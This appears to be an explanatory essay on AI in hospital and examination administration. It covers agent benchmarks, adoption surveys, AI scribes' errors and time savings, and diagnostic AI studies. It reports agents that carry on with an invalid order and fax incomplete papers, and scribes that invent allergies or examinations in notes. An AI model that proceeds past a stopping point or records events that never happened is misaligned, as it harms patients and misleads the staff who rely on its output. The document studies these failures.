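# Using AI for administrative work in health care and examinations

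## What counts as administrative work in hospitals and examinations

Administrative use of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving software the work that keeps an institution running, while people keep making the institution's core judgements. In a hospital, this work includes booking appointments, writing up consultations and sending out bills. In an examination board, the body that sets and marks public examinations, it includes registering candidates and adding up their marks. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) puts administrative spending in US health care at more than $1 trillion a year. Hospitals and examination boards are often told to give AI administrative work first and keep diagnosis, treatment and grading for people. To follow this advice, they have to separate administrative work from judgement, but a fair amount of their work does not fit clearly into either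 category.

### Three kinds of work

An administrative task helps keep an institution running and is not meant to decide a person's care or grade. A clinical decision is a judgement about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or urgency. An evaluative decision is a judgement about how good a person's work is or what that person is entitled to, such as a mark or a university place.

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a painful knee. A clerk books the appointment, which is an administrative task. The doctor who examines her and orders a scan makes a clinical decision. Afterwards the doctor writes a note in the electronic health record (the software in which a hospital keeps patients' notes, orders and messages), a coder converts the note into the standard diagnosis and procedure codes needed for billing, and the billing office sends the insurer a claim. These tasks are all administrative, as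 is requesting prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer may demand before it will pay for a scan. The insurer's response to that request is an evaluative decision because it determines what the patient is entitled to, even though it often depends on a medical question.

Administrative work in examinations includes registering candidates, checking the question paper for misprints, arranging invigilation (supervision of the examination room), scanning finished scripts, allocating the scans to markers and adding up the marks. Deciding what mark an essay deserves, or how many marks earn a top grade, is evaluative work. Automated text scoring, in which software trained on answers marked by people gives marks to new answers, is therefore evaluative too, even when the paper is routine.

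These definitions are based on the purpose of the work, which does not always match its effects. An invigilator's job is to keep order in the exam room, but a candidate reported for looking at a neighbour's paper can lose their result. Allocating scripts to markers is a clerical task, yet it can affect candidates' marks a good deal if some markers are harsher than others.

Bedi and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much judgement hospital paperwork requires. They watched administrative staff for more than 100 hours, wrote 135 test tasks with practising administrators, and broke the tasks into 1,698 steps that a grader could check. They classed 123 of those steps, about 7%, as clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis does not match a procedure, or knowing that a patient must try simpler treatment before an insurer will approve a scan. The category also includes spotting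 an expired authorisation, which takes no medical knowledge, so 7% is probably an overestimate. But everyone involved regarded these tasks as administrative, and in this test a single wrong step fails the whole task.

### Three kinds of software

Predictive models are the oldest of the three. A program analyses a hospital's past appointments to find which features went with missed visits. It then estimates the probability, say 0.3, that a patient will miss a new appointment. The same method can estimate the probability that an inpatient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital also needs a rule for acting on the probability. For a likely missed appointment, it might phone the patient or, less gently, book a second patient into the same slot. Two hospitals can therefore use the same model and treat patients quite differently.

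Language models learn from very large amounts of writing to continue a passage plausibly, and with the right instructions they can write a letter, a summary or a reply to a patient. The best-known administrative example is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the written note. The typical mistake is a fluent sentence with a wrong or invented detail, which a person can catch only by comparing the draft with what actually happened. Most institutions rely on human review, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes this review less reliable.

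Agents operate other programs. The software receives a picture of the screen or a structured description of the page, and a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a button, typing in a box or uploading a file. The browser carries out the action and the agent receives the new screen. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit. Bedi and colleagues built a mock health record, two mock insurers' websites and a mock fax system, and tested agents across all four. In their April 2026 results, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the tasks. An agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the individual steps right but completed fewer whole tasks than the best agent, because an average task has more than twelve steps and an error in any one of them fails the task.

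Scores have risen since. Steel.dev's leaderboard for the test lists 51.9% for two later Claude models. Anthropic ran those models with a different set-up, and the set-up affects scores a lot. The older Opus 4.6 also reaches 51.9% when it works from structured page descriptions instead of screenshots.

Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) describes an administrative task that many AI agents fail. An agent processing an order opens the patient's chart and finds the record of a required face-to-face examination. The record is dated more than six months ago, which makes the order invalid, so the agent should stop and write down why. A human clerk would consider this ordinary office work, and most of the skill in it is knowing when not to proceed. Many agents read the date correctly but carry on anyway, sometimes faxing the incomplete papers.

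### Four classes of tool

Administrative work can be classified by task or by the tools that hospitals buy. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), which reports on a summit that the medical journal JAMA convened, sorts health care AI into four classes.

Clinical tools support a clinician's decisions about diagnosis or treatment, such as software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Direct-to-consumer tools go straight to the public and need not involve a hospital or doctor. Examples are a phone app that diagnoses skin conditions and a smartwatch that detects falls. Business operations tools help an organisation run, and Angus and colleagues list software for billing codes, for supplies, and for scheduling patients and staff. Hybrid tools serve both business and clinical purposes, such as AI scribes, language models that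 reply to patients' messages, and websites that help patients book appointments based on what is wrong with them.

The advice to start with paperwork is hard to apply to the hybrid class, which includes AI scribes. From one recording, a scribe can produce a note, a bill and a suggested treatment plan. The billing coder uses the note to work out what to charge, and the next doctor uses it to learn what the patient said. If the draft leaves out an allergy, the mistake affects both the paperwork and the patient's care. A hospital could switch off the treatment suggestions and keep the transcription, which would bring the tool closer to clerical work, but it would still be writing the clinical record.

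Booking software can make clinical decisions, even though booking is usually counted as clerical work. If a person types in "chest pain" and the software offers a slot in three weeks, it has in effect judged how urgent the complaint is, which is a clinical decision.

The business operations class also includes tools that may affect patient care. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms, which might change how quickly patients get urgent surgery, for better or worse. The hospital might never trace the change to the software, because nobody has to evaluate such a tool before or after installing it. The 21st Century Cures Act, which classifies software by function, excludes software for administrative support, including scheduling and billing, from the definition of a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration does not review it. Hospitals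 also tend to test administrative models less than clinical ones. Whether a product is classified as clinical or business software therefore determines who, if anyone, evaluates it.

In prior authorisation, staff may not know what sort of case they have until they are halfway through it. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US body that assesses health technology, classifies requests by whether the paperwork is in order and whether the treatment meets the insurer's medical criteria. A request can fail on either ground or both. An imaging request with a missing document needs a clerk, while a request for 18 physiotherapy sessions where the guideline supports 12 needs someone who can judge whether the patient is an exception. PHTI notes that the difference is often invisible at submission, since a data error such as a mismatched insurance record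 can hide whether the request meets the medical criteria. Sending clerical cases to a machine and medical ones to a person therefore requires a sorting step that is itself part of the review.

### Three meanings of "low-stakes"

People who recommend starting with administrative work usually call it low-stakes. They may mean that an error does little harm, that staff will easily catch and undo an error, or that the output does not affect any decision about a person. A task can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

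A hospital letter can be "low-stakes", in the sense that it does not affect a decision, and still harm a patient if it contains an error. For example, a doctor might order a scan for a man with suspected cancer, and the hospital's software might put the wrong date in the appointment letter. The man arrives a week late and has missed his slot, which delays his diagnosis by a month. Nobody notices the error until he reaches the reception desk, when it is too late to prevent the delay.

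Adding up examination marks gives nearly the opposite result. The stakes are high because a wrong total can lower a candidate's grade and because the total is used directly to decide that grade. But adding the marks again before the results go out takes almost no effort and will find the mistake, and a computer that only adds will hardly ever make one.

The three claims also need different evidence. Showing that errors do little harm requires following what happens to the people affected. Showing that staff will catch errors requires evidence about the staff and how many drafts they have to check in an afternoon. Whether an output affects a decision depends on how people use it, which the software vendor may not know. The European Union's AI Act uses a version of this last criterion, based on whether a system materially influences the outcome of a decision.

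### How much hospitals already use

The fullest figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology and the federal government publishes analyses of the answers. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. They most often used it to predict which inpatients would get worse, but administrative uses grew fastest. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

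Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey, which 2,203 hospitals answered. They found that 81% used AI of some kind. Generative AI, which mostly means language models, was used by 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. Predictive AI was used by 69%, down from 71%, most likely because Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the 2024 figure left those answers out.

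The table sets some of the uses in the 2025 survey beside the classes from the JAMA summit.

| Use of AI | Share of all US hospitals, 2025 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% | Hybrid |
| Predicting inpatients' health or risks | 70% | Clinical |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% | Clinical |
| Scheduling | 53% | Business operations |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% | Business operations |
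| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% | Business operations |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% | Hybrid |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | Clinical |
| Writing prior authorisation requests | 30% | Business operations |

The 53% for billing and for scheduling is a share of all hospitals, while the 2024 percentages are shares of only those that already had predictive AI, so they cannot be compared directly. As shares of all hospitals, the 2024 figures are roughly 43% for billing and 48% for scheduling, so use was still growing, though more slowly. The survey's example of AI in billing is "propensity to pay", an estimate of how likely a patient is to pay the bill, and one of its examples for scheduling is predicting who will miss an appointment. Both are forecasts about individual people, although the headings suggest routine office work.

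A commercial survey from 2026 found a similar trend but a lower total. Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems and found that 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*). The larger survey is the better guide to the level of adoption because 120 is a small sample and a health system can own many hospitals.

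Small rural hospitals usually adopt new technology later than others, and they still trail in predictive AI. Those with the federal "critical access" designation were about 8 percentage points less likely to use it than comparable hospitals. For generative AI, Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant gap. They suggest that hospitals see its operational and administrative uses as lower-risk, and that it depends less on well-structured data. This is an informed guess, because the survey did not ask hospitals for their reasons. If it is right, the view that paperwork is a safe place to start already influences what hospitals buy. The AI product they have bought most widely, the AI scribe, combines administrative and clinical work.

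## The arguments for and against starting with administrative work

The argument for giving AI the paperwork first has four premises:

1. An error in paperwork usually does less harm than an error in diagnosis, treatment or marking.
2. Paperwork takes so much staff time and money that there is a lot to gain.
3. An institution that learns to run AI on its paperwork will be better prepared to use it for clinical and evaluative decisions.
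4. People make clerical errors too, so software only has to do as well as the clerks.

### Why start with paperwork

The claim that administrative errors do less harm compares single errors. A clerk who types the wrong postcode sends a letter to the wrong address, while a doctor who prescribes ten times the right dose can kill someone. Richwine and colleagues think that hospitals reason this way when they buy generative AI. The hospitals are surely right about the typical error, but the comparison doesn't cover how many errors there will be.

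The claim about money has better figures behind it. Bedi and colleagues take their figure of more than $1 trillion a year for US health administration from a 2023 paper by Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and two co-authors. Administration is usually said to account for about a quarter of US health spending. That is at the high end, since $1 trillion is about a fifth of the roughly $4.9 trillion the country spent on health in 2023. These figures measure what administration costs, not what AI could save. Some of the money pays insurers to check claims and hospitals to respond, and this work might cost as much as before if both sides had faster software. Saving staff time is a more modest argument and perhaps a better one, since a nurse on hold with an insurer is not with a patient. Trials of AI scribes have found mixed results on how much time they save doctors.

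There is some indirect evidence for the learning premise. Bedi and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5 on 100 of their 135 administrative tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 14 of them, up from 6 before training. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models, completed 9. Steel.dev reports that agents that had completed fewer than one task in six completed more than 90% once their prompts spelled out the steps of each task. So these agents mostly lacked knowledge of how the office works, which an institution can write down. But whoever writes out the steps for a case must already know what the case needs, and finding that out is a large part of a clerk's job.

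It is less clear that lessons from administrative work carry over to clinical work. After two years with billing software, a hospital will know more about contracts, connecting programs to its records and training staff, but it will know how often the software is wrong only if someone has tracked its errors.

Human staff do make clerical errors, but this premise is hard to reconcile with the premise that such errors do little harm. Bedi and colleagues point out that administrative tasks contribute to preventable medical errors, which is a good reason to want better clerical work, but also to doubt that clerical errors are harmless. A defender can correctly answer that AI should be compared with a tired clerk rather than with perfection, since human staff would also score below 100% under Bedi and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule. But that comparison requires the clerk's error rate. Bedi and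 colleagues asked two experienced billing specialists to check that 40 of the tasks were realistic, but they give no score for human staff doing the same tasks.

### How small errors add up

A hospital group might read 20,000 chest X-rays in a year and send a million letters. The usual way to compare two such systems is to multiply four numbers:

expected harm = cases × error rate × share of errors not caught × average harm per uncaught error

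The premise that paperwork errors do less harm concerns only the last number, the harm per error. The following example and all its figures are invented. One system writes appointment letters, and the other marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays for a radiologist, who makes the final reading. Harm is measured in days of healthy life lost.

| Invented example | Appointment letters | Chest X-rays |
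|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share not caught | 30% | 5% |
| Uncaught errors | 3,000 | 50 |
| Average harm per uncaught error | 1 day | 40 days |
| Total harm | 3,000 days | 2,000 days |

An uncaught X-ray error is forty times as harmful as an uncaught letter error, but the letter errors still do 50% more harm in total. The harm from a letter error averages one day but varies widely. Ninety-nine wrong letters in a hundred might cost the patient only a wasted bus fare, while the hundredth delays a cancer diagnosis and the patient loses a hundred days.

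The ranking depends on the share of errors that nobody catches. If the hospital also texts patients their appointment dates from the booking system, and patients call when the two dates differ, the uncaught share for letters might fall to 15% and the harm to 1,500 days. If the radiologist comes to trust the software and misses 10% of its errors instead of 5%, the X-ray system's harm doubles to 4,000 days. Experiments can measure how well people catch errors, and reviewers of AI-drafted messages to patients have missed many.

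The reply to this objection is that a hospital deciding whether to buy software should look at how much harm it prevents, not the total harm that remains. Suppose that, before the software, clerks got 2% of the letters wrong, with the same chance of anyone noticing. Their errors caused 6,000 days of harm a year, so the software prevents 3,000. Suppose also that radiologists working alone left 80 errors, which caused 3,200 days of harm. The X-ray software then prevents 1,200. In this invented hospital, the letter system does more harm than the X-ray system but is the better purchase. The total still helps the hospital decide how much effort to put into testing and checking, and a system that does 3,000 days of harm a year deserves more of both than the word "clerical" suggests.

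Averages also don't show how errors cluster. A clerk who misreads a date gets one letter wrong, while a fault in a template puts the wrong date on every letter from the same clinic until someone notices. That may happen quickly, because many patients turn up on the wrong day. Rare, scattered software errors can go unnoticed for much longer.

### How often agents get office work wrong

To use the formula, a hospital needs an error rate, and for agents it could start with Bedi and colleagues' HealthAdminBench. The benchmark has three kinds of tasks. In prior authorisation tasks, the agent checks whether approval is needed and, if so, requests it. In appeals tasks, the insurer has refused to pay, and the agent must decide whether to write off the money, correct the claim or appeal. In equipment tasks, the agent sends a supplier the documents for an item such as a wheelchair. The table shows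 the results of the best agent in the original study, which used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share with a clinical reasoning step | Completed by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | 15 | 7% | 73% |
| Prior authorisation | 60 | 60% | 38% |
| Appeals and refused claims | 60 | 72% | 25% |

Few of the test's steps require clinical reasoning, but these steps appear in most of the prior authorisation and appeals tasks. They are among the hardest for agents. The Opus agent got 61% of them right and the GPT-5.4 agent got 77%, while both got about 96% of the steps that only required finding information. Clinical reasoning can't fully explain the low scores on the prior authorisation and appeals tasks, because those tasks are also longer.

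When a task counts as finished only if every step is right, longer tasks are much harder to finish. The GPT-5.4 agent got 82.8% of steps right. If its errors were spread randomly across steps, it would finish about 9% of tasks of the average length, 12.6 steps. It finished 26.7%, so its errors were concentrated in some tasks. With randomly spread errors, an agent would have to get about 99.2% of steps right to finish 90% of tasks of that length.

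Bedi and colleagues read the Opus agent's logs and found three recurring causes of failure. Some tasks need information from the health record that the insurer's website requires only later. A person would go back and get it, but the agent rarely did and often ran out of steps. Agents also avoided downloading and uploading files, even when the task was mainly to send a document. Finally, agents lost track of important details because they could see only their recent steps and often failed to record those details in the notepad provided.

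Some of these failures would do much more harm than others in a real office. If an agent runs out of steps, the job is visibly unfinished and a clerk picks it up. If an agent faxes incomplete papers, as Stanford Medicine describes, the job looks finished, and the patient may wait weeks before anyone learns that the supplier has rejected the order. The test scores both as failures, so its results help in estimating the error rate in the formula but are of little use in estimating the share of errors that go uncaught.

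Later models do better. In Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 each scored 51.9%, Claude Mythos Preview scored 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%. Anthropic let each model try each task once and supplied files of instructions for each website. Opus 4.8 graded the written answers, including its own. Steel.dev has no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 models or for newer Claude models. Scores on other tests have climbed quickly this year, so the best agents now probably do better than 52%.

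The mock systems are also easier than real ones in some ways and harder in others. They leave out login codes, sessions that time out and websites that change their layout without warning. But they give the agent only one attempt and no colleague to ask, whereas a sensible hospital would allow retries and questions.

AI agents also have trouble handling many cases in one session. In one run of CHI-Bench, a test built by a coalition of more than 20 institutions, agents had to handle 25 cases in a single session, and the best system completed under 4%, according to WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*. This result may matter more than the score on single cases, because office work mostly comes in long queues. A hospital can partly avoid the problem by starting a fresh session for each case.

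### Who tests the clerical software

A hospital can learn its own error rate only by testing the software on its own data, which is called local evaluation. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is, using 2,425 US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether the models work worse for some groups of patients than for others. That is about 40% and 29% of all hospitals.

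Hospitals tested billing models less often than models that predict inpatients' risk. Critics of the advice to start with administrative work take this as evidence that the word "administrative" makes people less careful. The exemption of billing software from medical-device review also suggests this.

A more charitable explanation is that billing errors tend to come to light without testing. When an insurer refuses a wrong claim, the billing office finds out within weeks. A hospital gets no such notice when a model fails to flag a deteriorating patient, so it has more reason to test that model in advance. But this explanation covers only errors that somebody has a motive to report. An insurer will not complain about a bill that is too low, and a patient whom the software wrongly classes as unlikely to pay may never learn why the hospital asked for a deposit.

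Nong and colleagues' figures also show that weak testing is not limited to administrative uses. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, reports that 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients would fare. Since 39% of the hospitals with models reported no local accuracy test, at least 31% must have been making predictions about inpatients without one. Whether a hospital tests its models seems to depend on money as well as on how their use is labelled. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. But 79% of the hospitals with models used ones from the company that supplied their electronic health record, and a small hospital may have nobody on staff who could test such a model. Labelling the model "higher-risk" instead of "administrative" would not help that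 hospital much.

### Where the paperwork goes next

Clerical outputs also affect decisions, often ones the clerk never hears about. Suppose a doctor orders a blood test to rule out diabetes, and coding software records the order as a diagnosis of diabetes. The insurer pays the bill, so nobody complains. A year later, the hospital uses a model to find high-risk outpatients, and the model treats the patient as diabetic. A hurried doctor also sees the code and plans an operation around a disease the patient does not have.

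Supporters reply that many clerical outputs play no part in decisions about patients or students. A rota for invigilators or an order for printer paper can be wrong without affecting anyone's care or grade, and a doctor who doubts a code can look up the original test. On this view, institutions should sort tasks by where the output ends up, not by which department produces it. That seems right, but the person installing the software may not know where its output will end up. Hospitals store records for decades, and the model that misread the diabetes code may not have existed when the software recorded that code.

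A more radical objection is that some writing and reading is part of the judgement itself. A doctor who has to put the reason for a scan into one sentence may discover that there isn't a good reason. Someone who only approves a fluent draft has less chance to notice this. On the other hand, doctors have dictated notes to secretaries for generations without this being seen as handing over medical work, and many write up their notes in the evening, after treatment has begun. Typing also takes the doctor's eyes off the patient. The disagreement is about when the doctor does the thinking. If it all happens during the conversation, the scribe takes over only the typing, but if some of it happens during the writing, the hospital has handed over part of a clinical decision and treated it as administrative work. The answer probably differs between a repeat prescription and a puzzling new patient,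 so a single rule for all notes is unlikely to be right.

A marker who reads an AI summary of an examination essay is judging the summary rather than the candidate's own writing. Software can scan the pages and add up the marks without affecting how the marker reads the essay. It can also convert bad handwriting into type without affecting this, unless it replaces an illegible word with a plausible guess, which may improve or ruin the candidate's argument.

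### Cheaper paperwork, and more of it

The case for starting with administrative work assumes that the amount of paperwork stays the same when it becomes cheaper to do. But some paperwork is limited only by how tedious it is. For example, if a hospital wins 40% of its appeals against refused claims and spends $150 of staff time on each one, an appeal is worth making only when the claim exceeds $375, because 40% of $375 is $150. If software cuts the cost of an appeal to $10, every claim above $25 becomes worth appealing. The insurer then receives many times more appeals and buys software to answer them.

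This would not all be waste. In the example, the insurer should have paid 40% of the small claims that the hospital used to write off, and some of those bills might otherwise have gone to patients. But both sides now rely on software to read what the other side's software wrote. CHI-Bench tested a similar arrangement, in which one AI submitted prior authorisation requests and a second reviewed them for the insurer, and no task succeeded. Better models will change that result, but the incentive to send more will remain. Candidates would have the same incentive if software wrote their requests to an examination board for a re-mark. Hospitals may also use AI to bill for more, which would increase insurers' spending but not anyone's workload.

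### The benefit given up

The opposite objection is that starting with administrative work is too cautious. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026), doubts that AI will take over health care soon but thinks it could do more to assist doctors if people let it. If AI now diagnoses better than physicians, a hospital that uses it only for paperwork misses diagnoses every year that AI could have caught, and the patients harmed should count as much as those harmed by software errors.

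The evidence for this has become substantial. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents discuss a case much as a panel of doctors would. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), also by Microsoft's researchers, first described the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step consultations. The doctor or the AI starts with a little information, chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

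EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, while generalist physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more ordinary emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to order fewer expensive tests still scored 81% on the difficult cases.

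The comparison with physicians has improved since the first version of the study. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that Microsoft had tested only 21 physicians and had not let them use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new study let physicians use reference works, which raised their score by 14 points and left a gap of 47 points between them and the AI. It still compared the AI with individual generalists, whereas a hospital would call in specialists for a baffling case.

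In simulated cases, the answers to the AI's questions also come from a written case that a doctor has already put in order, while a real patient forgets symptoms, plays them down or mentions the important one on the way out. The software does not have to notice physical signs, such as a patient looking grey. Every case in the journal has a diagnosis, usually a rare one, so the test cannot show how often the system would send a person with nothing much wrong for a biopsy. That is a serious gap, because most people who see a doctor do not have a rare disease. The simulation also stops at the diagnosis, so it does not show whether anyone would have received better treatment or recovered sooner. Researchers writing in Nature Medicine have made a broader version of this complaint and want standard tests closer to real clinical work before hospitals install such systems, according to GMJ News'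 *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

A second study in Science, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, used real emergency department cases. OpenAI's o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of them, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so a current model would very likely do better. The gap was 12 patients in every 100, compared with 33 in Microsoft's simulated emergency cases. The two studies used different models, doctors and scoring, so the difference cannot all come from the simulation. A gain of 12 in 100 would still be large for an emergency department that sees tens of thousands of people a year, but patients would benefit only where the better diagnosis arrived in time and changed the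 treatment.

These results also weaken an assumption behind the advice to start with administrative work, that such work is easier for software than clinical work. In published tests, AI now scores higher at naming a rare disease than at completing an insurer's form. In CHI-Bench, agents likewise scored 41% on utilisation review (the insurer's judgement of whether a treatment is justified) and 29% on the paperwork requesting the treatment. The diagnosis and form scores can't be compared exactly, because a diagnosis is one answer and a form has many places to make a mistake. Still, a hospital that starts with paperwork because it expects AI to be more reliable there may be wrong about which work AI does better.

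Doctors can use AI in diagnosis and still make the decisions themselves. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors of the Boston study, suggests treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. A doctor reads a second opinion before acting on it and may catch its errors, whereas most appointment letters get no such check. The check is imperfect, because a doctor who had the right answer may abandon it for a wrong one that the AI states confidently.

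Microsoft plans a study of this kind with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients there will talk to MAI-DxO, doctors will assess the same patients independently, and researchers will compare the results. The company has not given a start date.

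## AI note-takers in consultations

Most US hospitals now use AI scribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 different scribes in use in England's National Health Service (NHS). Hospitals buy scribes to spare doctors the typing, but writing a note also means deciding which parts of a medical conversation matter.

### From conversation to record

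A scribe usually works as follows:

1. The clinician tells the patient about the software and starts recording, often on a phone.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript. Some products also label who is speaking.
3. A language model rewrites the transcript as a note under standard headings.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.
5. The note goes into the electronic health record. Some products also draft a letter, suggest codes for the conditions mentioned, or propose follow-up tasks.

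Rewriting the conversation as a note requires the most judgement, because patients rarely tell their story in the order a note requires. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the use of Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, in Stanford's emergency department. It drafts four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The model must sort the relevant remarks into these sections and leave out the rest, such as talk about parking.

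Doctors can check a doubtful sentence in an AI-written note against the recording or transcript only while these exist. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. After that, the only accounts of the consultation were the note and people's memories.

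### Where the errors come in

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from two existing research collections, one made with real British clinicians and actors playing the patients. No real patient was at risk, and the researchers could compare every note with a transcript.

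Some errors probably come from speech recognition. One AI scribe turned Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Another recorded a blood sugar result of about 7.7% as 7.0%. Dropped words can be more serious. Stanciuc reports that a patient in England had a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage.

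Scribes also attach facts to the wrong person or visit. In Fox and colleagues' consultations, a scribe recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which matters because doctors use family history to estimate a patient's own risk. When a clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, the note recorded the explanation as part of the current visit. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that the software can also mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

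When the recording is unclear or there is nothing to put under a heading, the model may invent something plausible. One note named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, when the name was inaudible. Another patient had chest pain, and the recording missed their answer about allergies. The note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead an emergency team to withhold a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. In one call the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding.

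Other notes name the right test or drug but misstate whether it has been done or prescribed. A heart tracing that reception still had to arrange appeared as done that day, and a choice between two antibiotics appeared as two prescriptions. These errors are dangerous because they look ordinary, and a colleague who reads that the tracing is done has no reason to order it.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that a clinician can read a false sentence and delete it, but has to remember the consultation to notice that a sentence is missing. One of the three scribes repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient, while keeping the advice that followed from it. A scribe also misses whatever nobody says. A physiotherapist learns a lot from how a joint moves under the hand, but those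 findings won't be in the note unless the physiotherapist says them aloud or types them in afterwards.

Patients may also leave things out if they know that software is listening, and even an accurate note would then be incomplete. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, carried out for the patient watchdog. About 48% would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. The poll measured comfort, not behaviour, so it can't show how many people would withhold information.

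### How much time scribes save

Doctors who choose to use a scribe are probably keener on it than their colleagues, and they might have become faster at writing notes without it. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning the software at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports such a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Paul Lukac's team assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or no scribe for two months from November 2024.

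Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe. DAX cut it by 1.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Nabla users got 41 seconds faster per note, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster. The software therefore probably saved about 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes over a day of 20 patients. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole gain came from those visits, it saved over a minute for each note it drafted.

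A larger but non-randomised study appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2026. Mass General Brigham, one of the hospital groups that ran it, summarises it in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US institutions over more than two years. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the health record overall. They therefore spent about three more minutes a day on other tasks in the record.

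The scribe users also saw half an extra patient a week. They saved 16 minutes a day, or 80 minutes over a five-day week, and half a visit takes much less than that, so the extra patients can't account for most of the saved time. Work in the record outside office hours hardly differed between the groups, so the rest of the saved time did not measurably shorten their evenings. The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, but this doesn't show whether scribes also lead hospitals to bill more for each visit.

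Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. Hospitals that push the others to use it more might not see the same savings, because the heavy users may be the doctors whose consultations suit the software, such as those who see one talkative patient at a time about a single problem.

Studies without a comparison group tend to find bigger savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review, includes a study of 12 dermatologists whose documentation time fell by 22%. It also includes a study of 3,442 physicians whose time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit. Their colleagues without the software went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the physicians who used it saved 12 seconds more per visit.

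### Why burnout may fall more than minutes do

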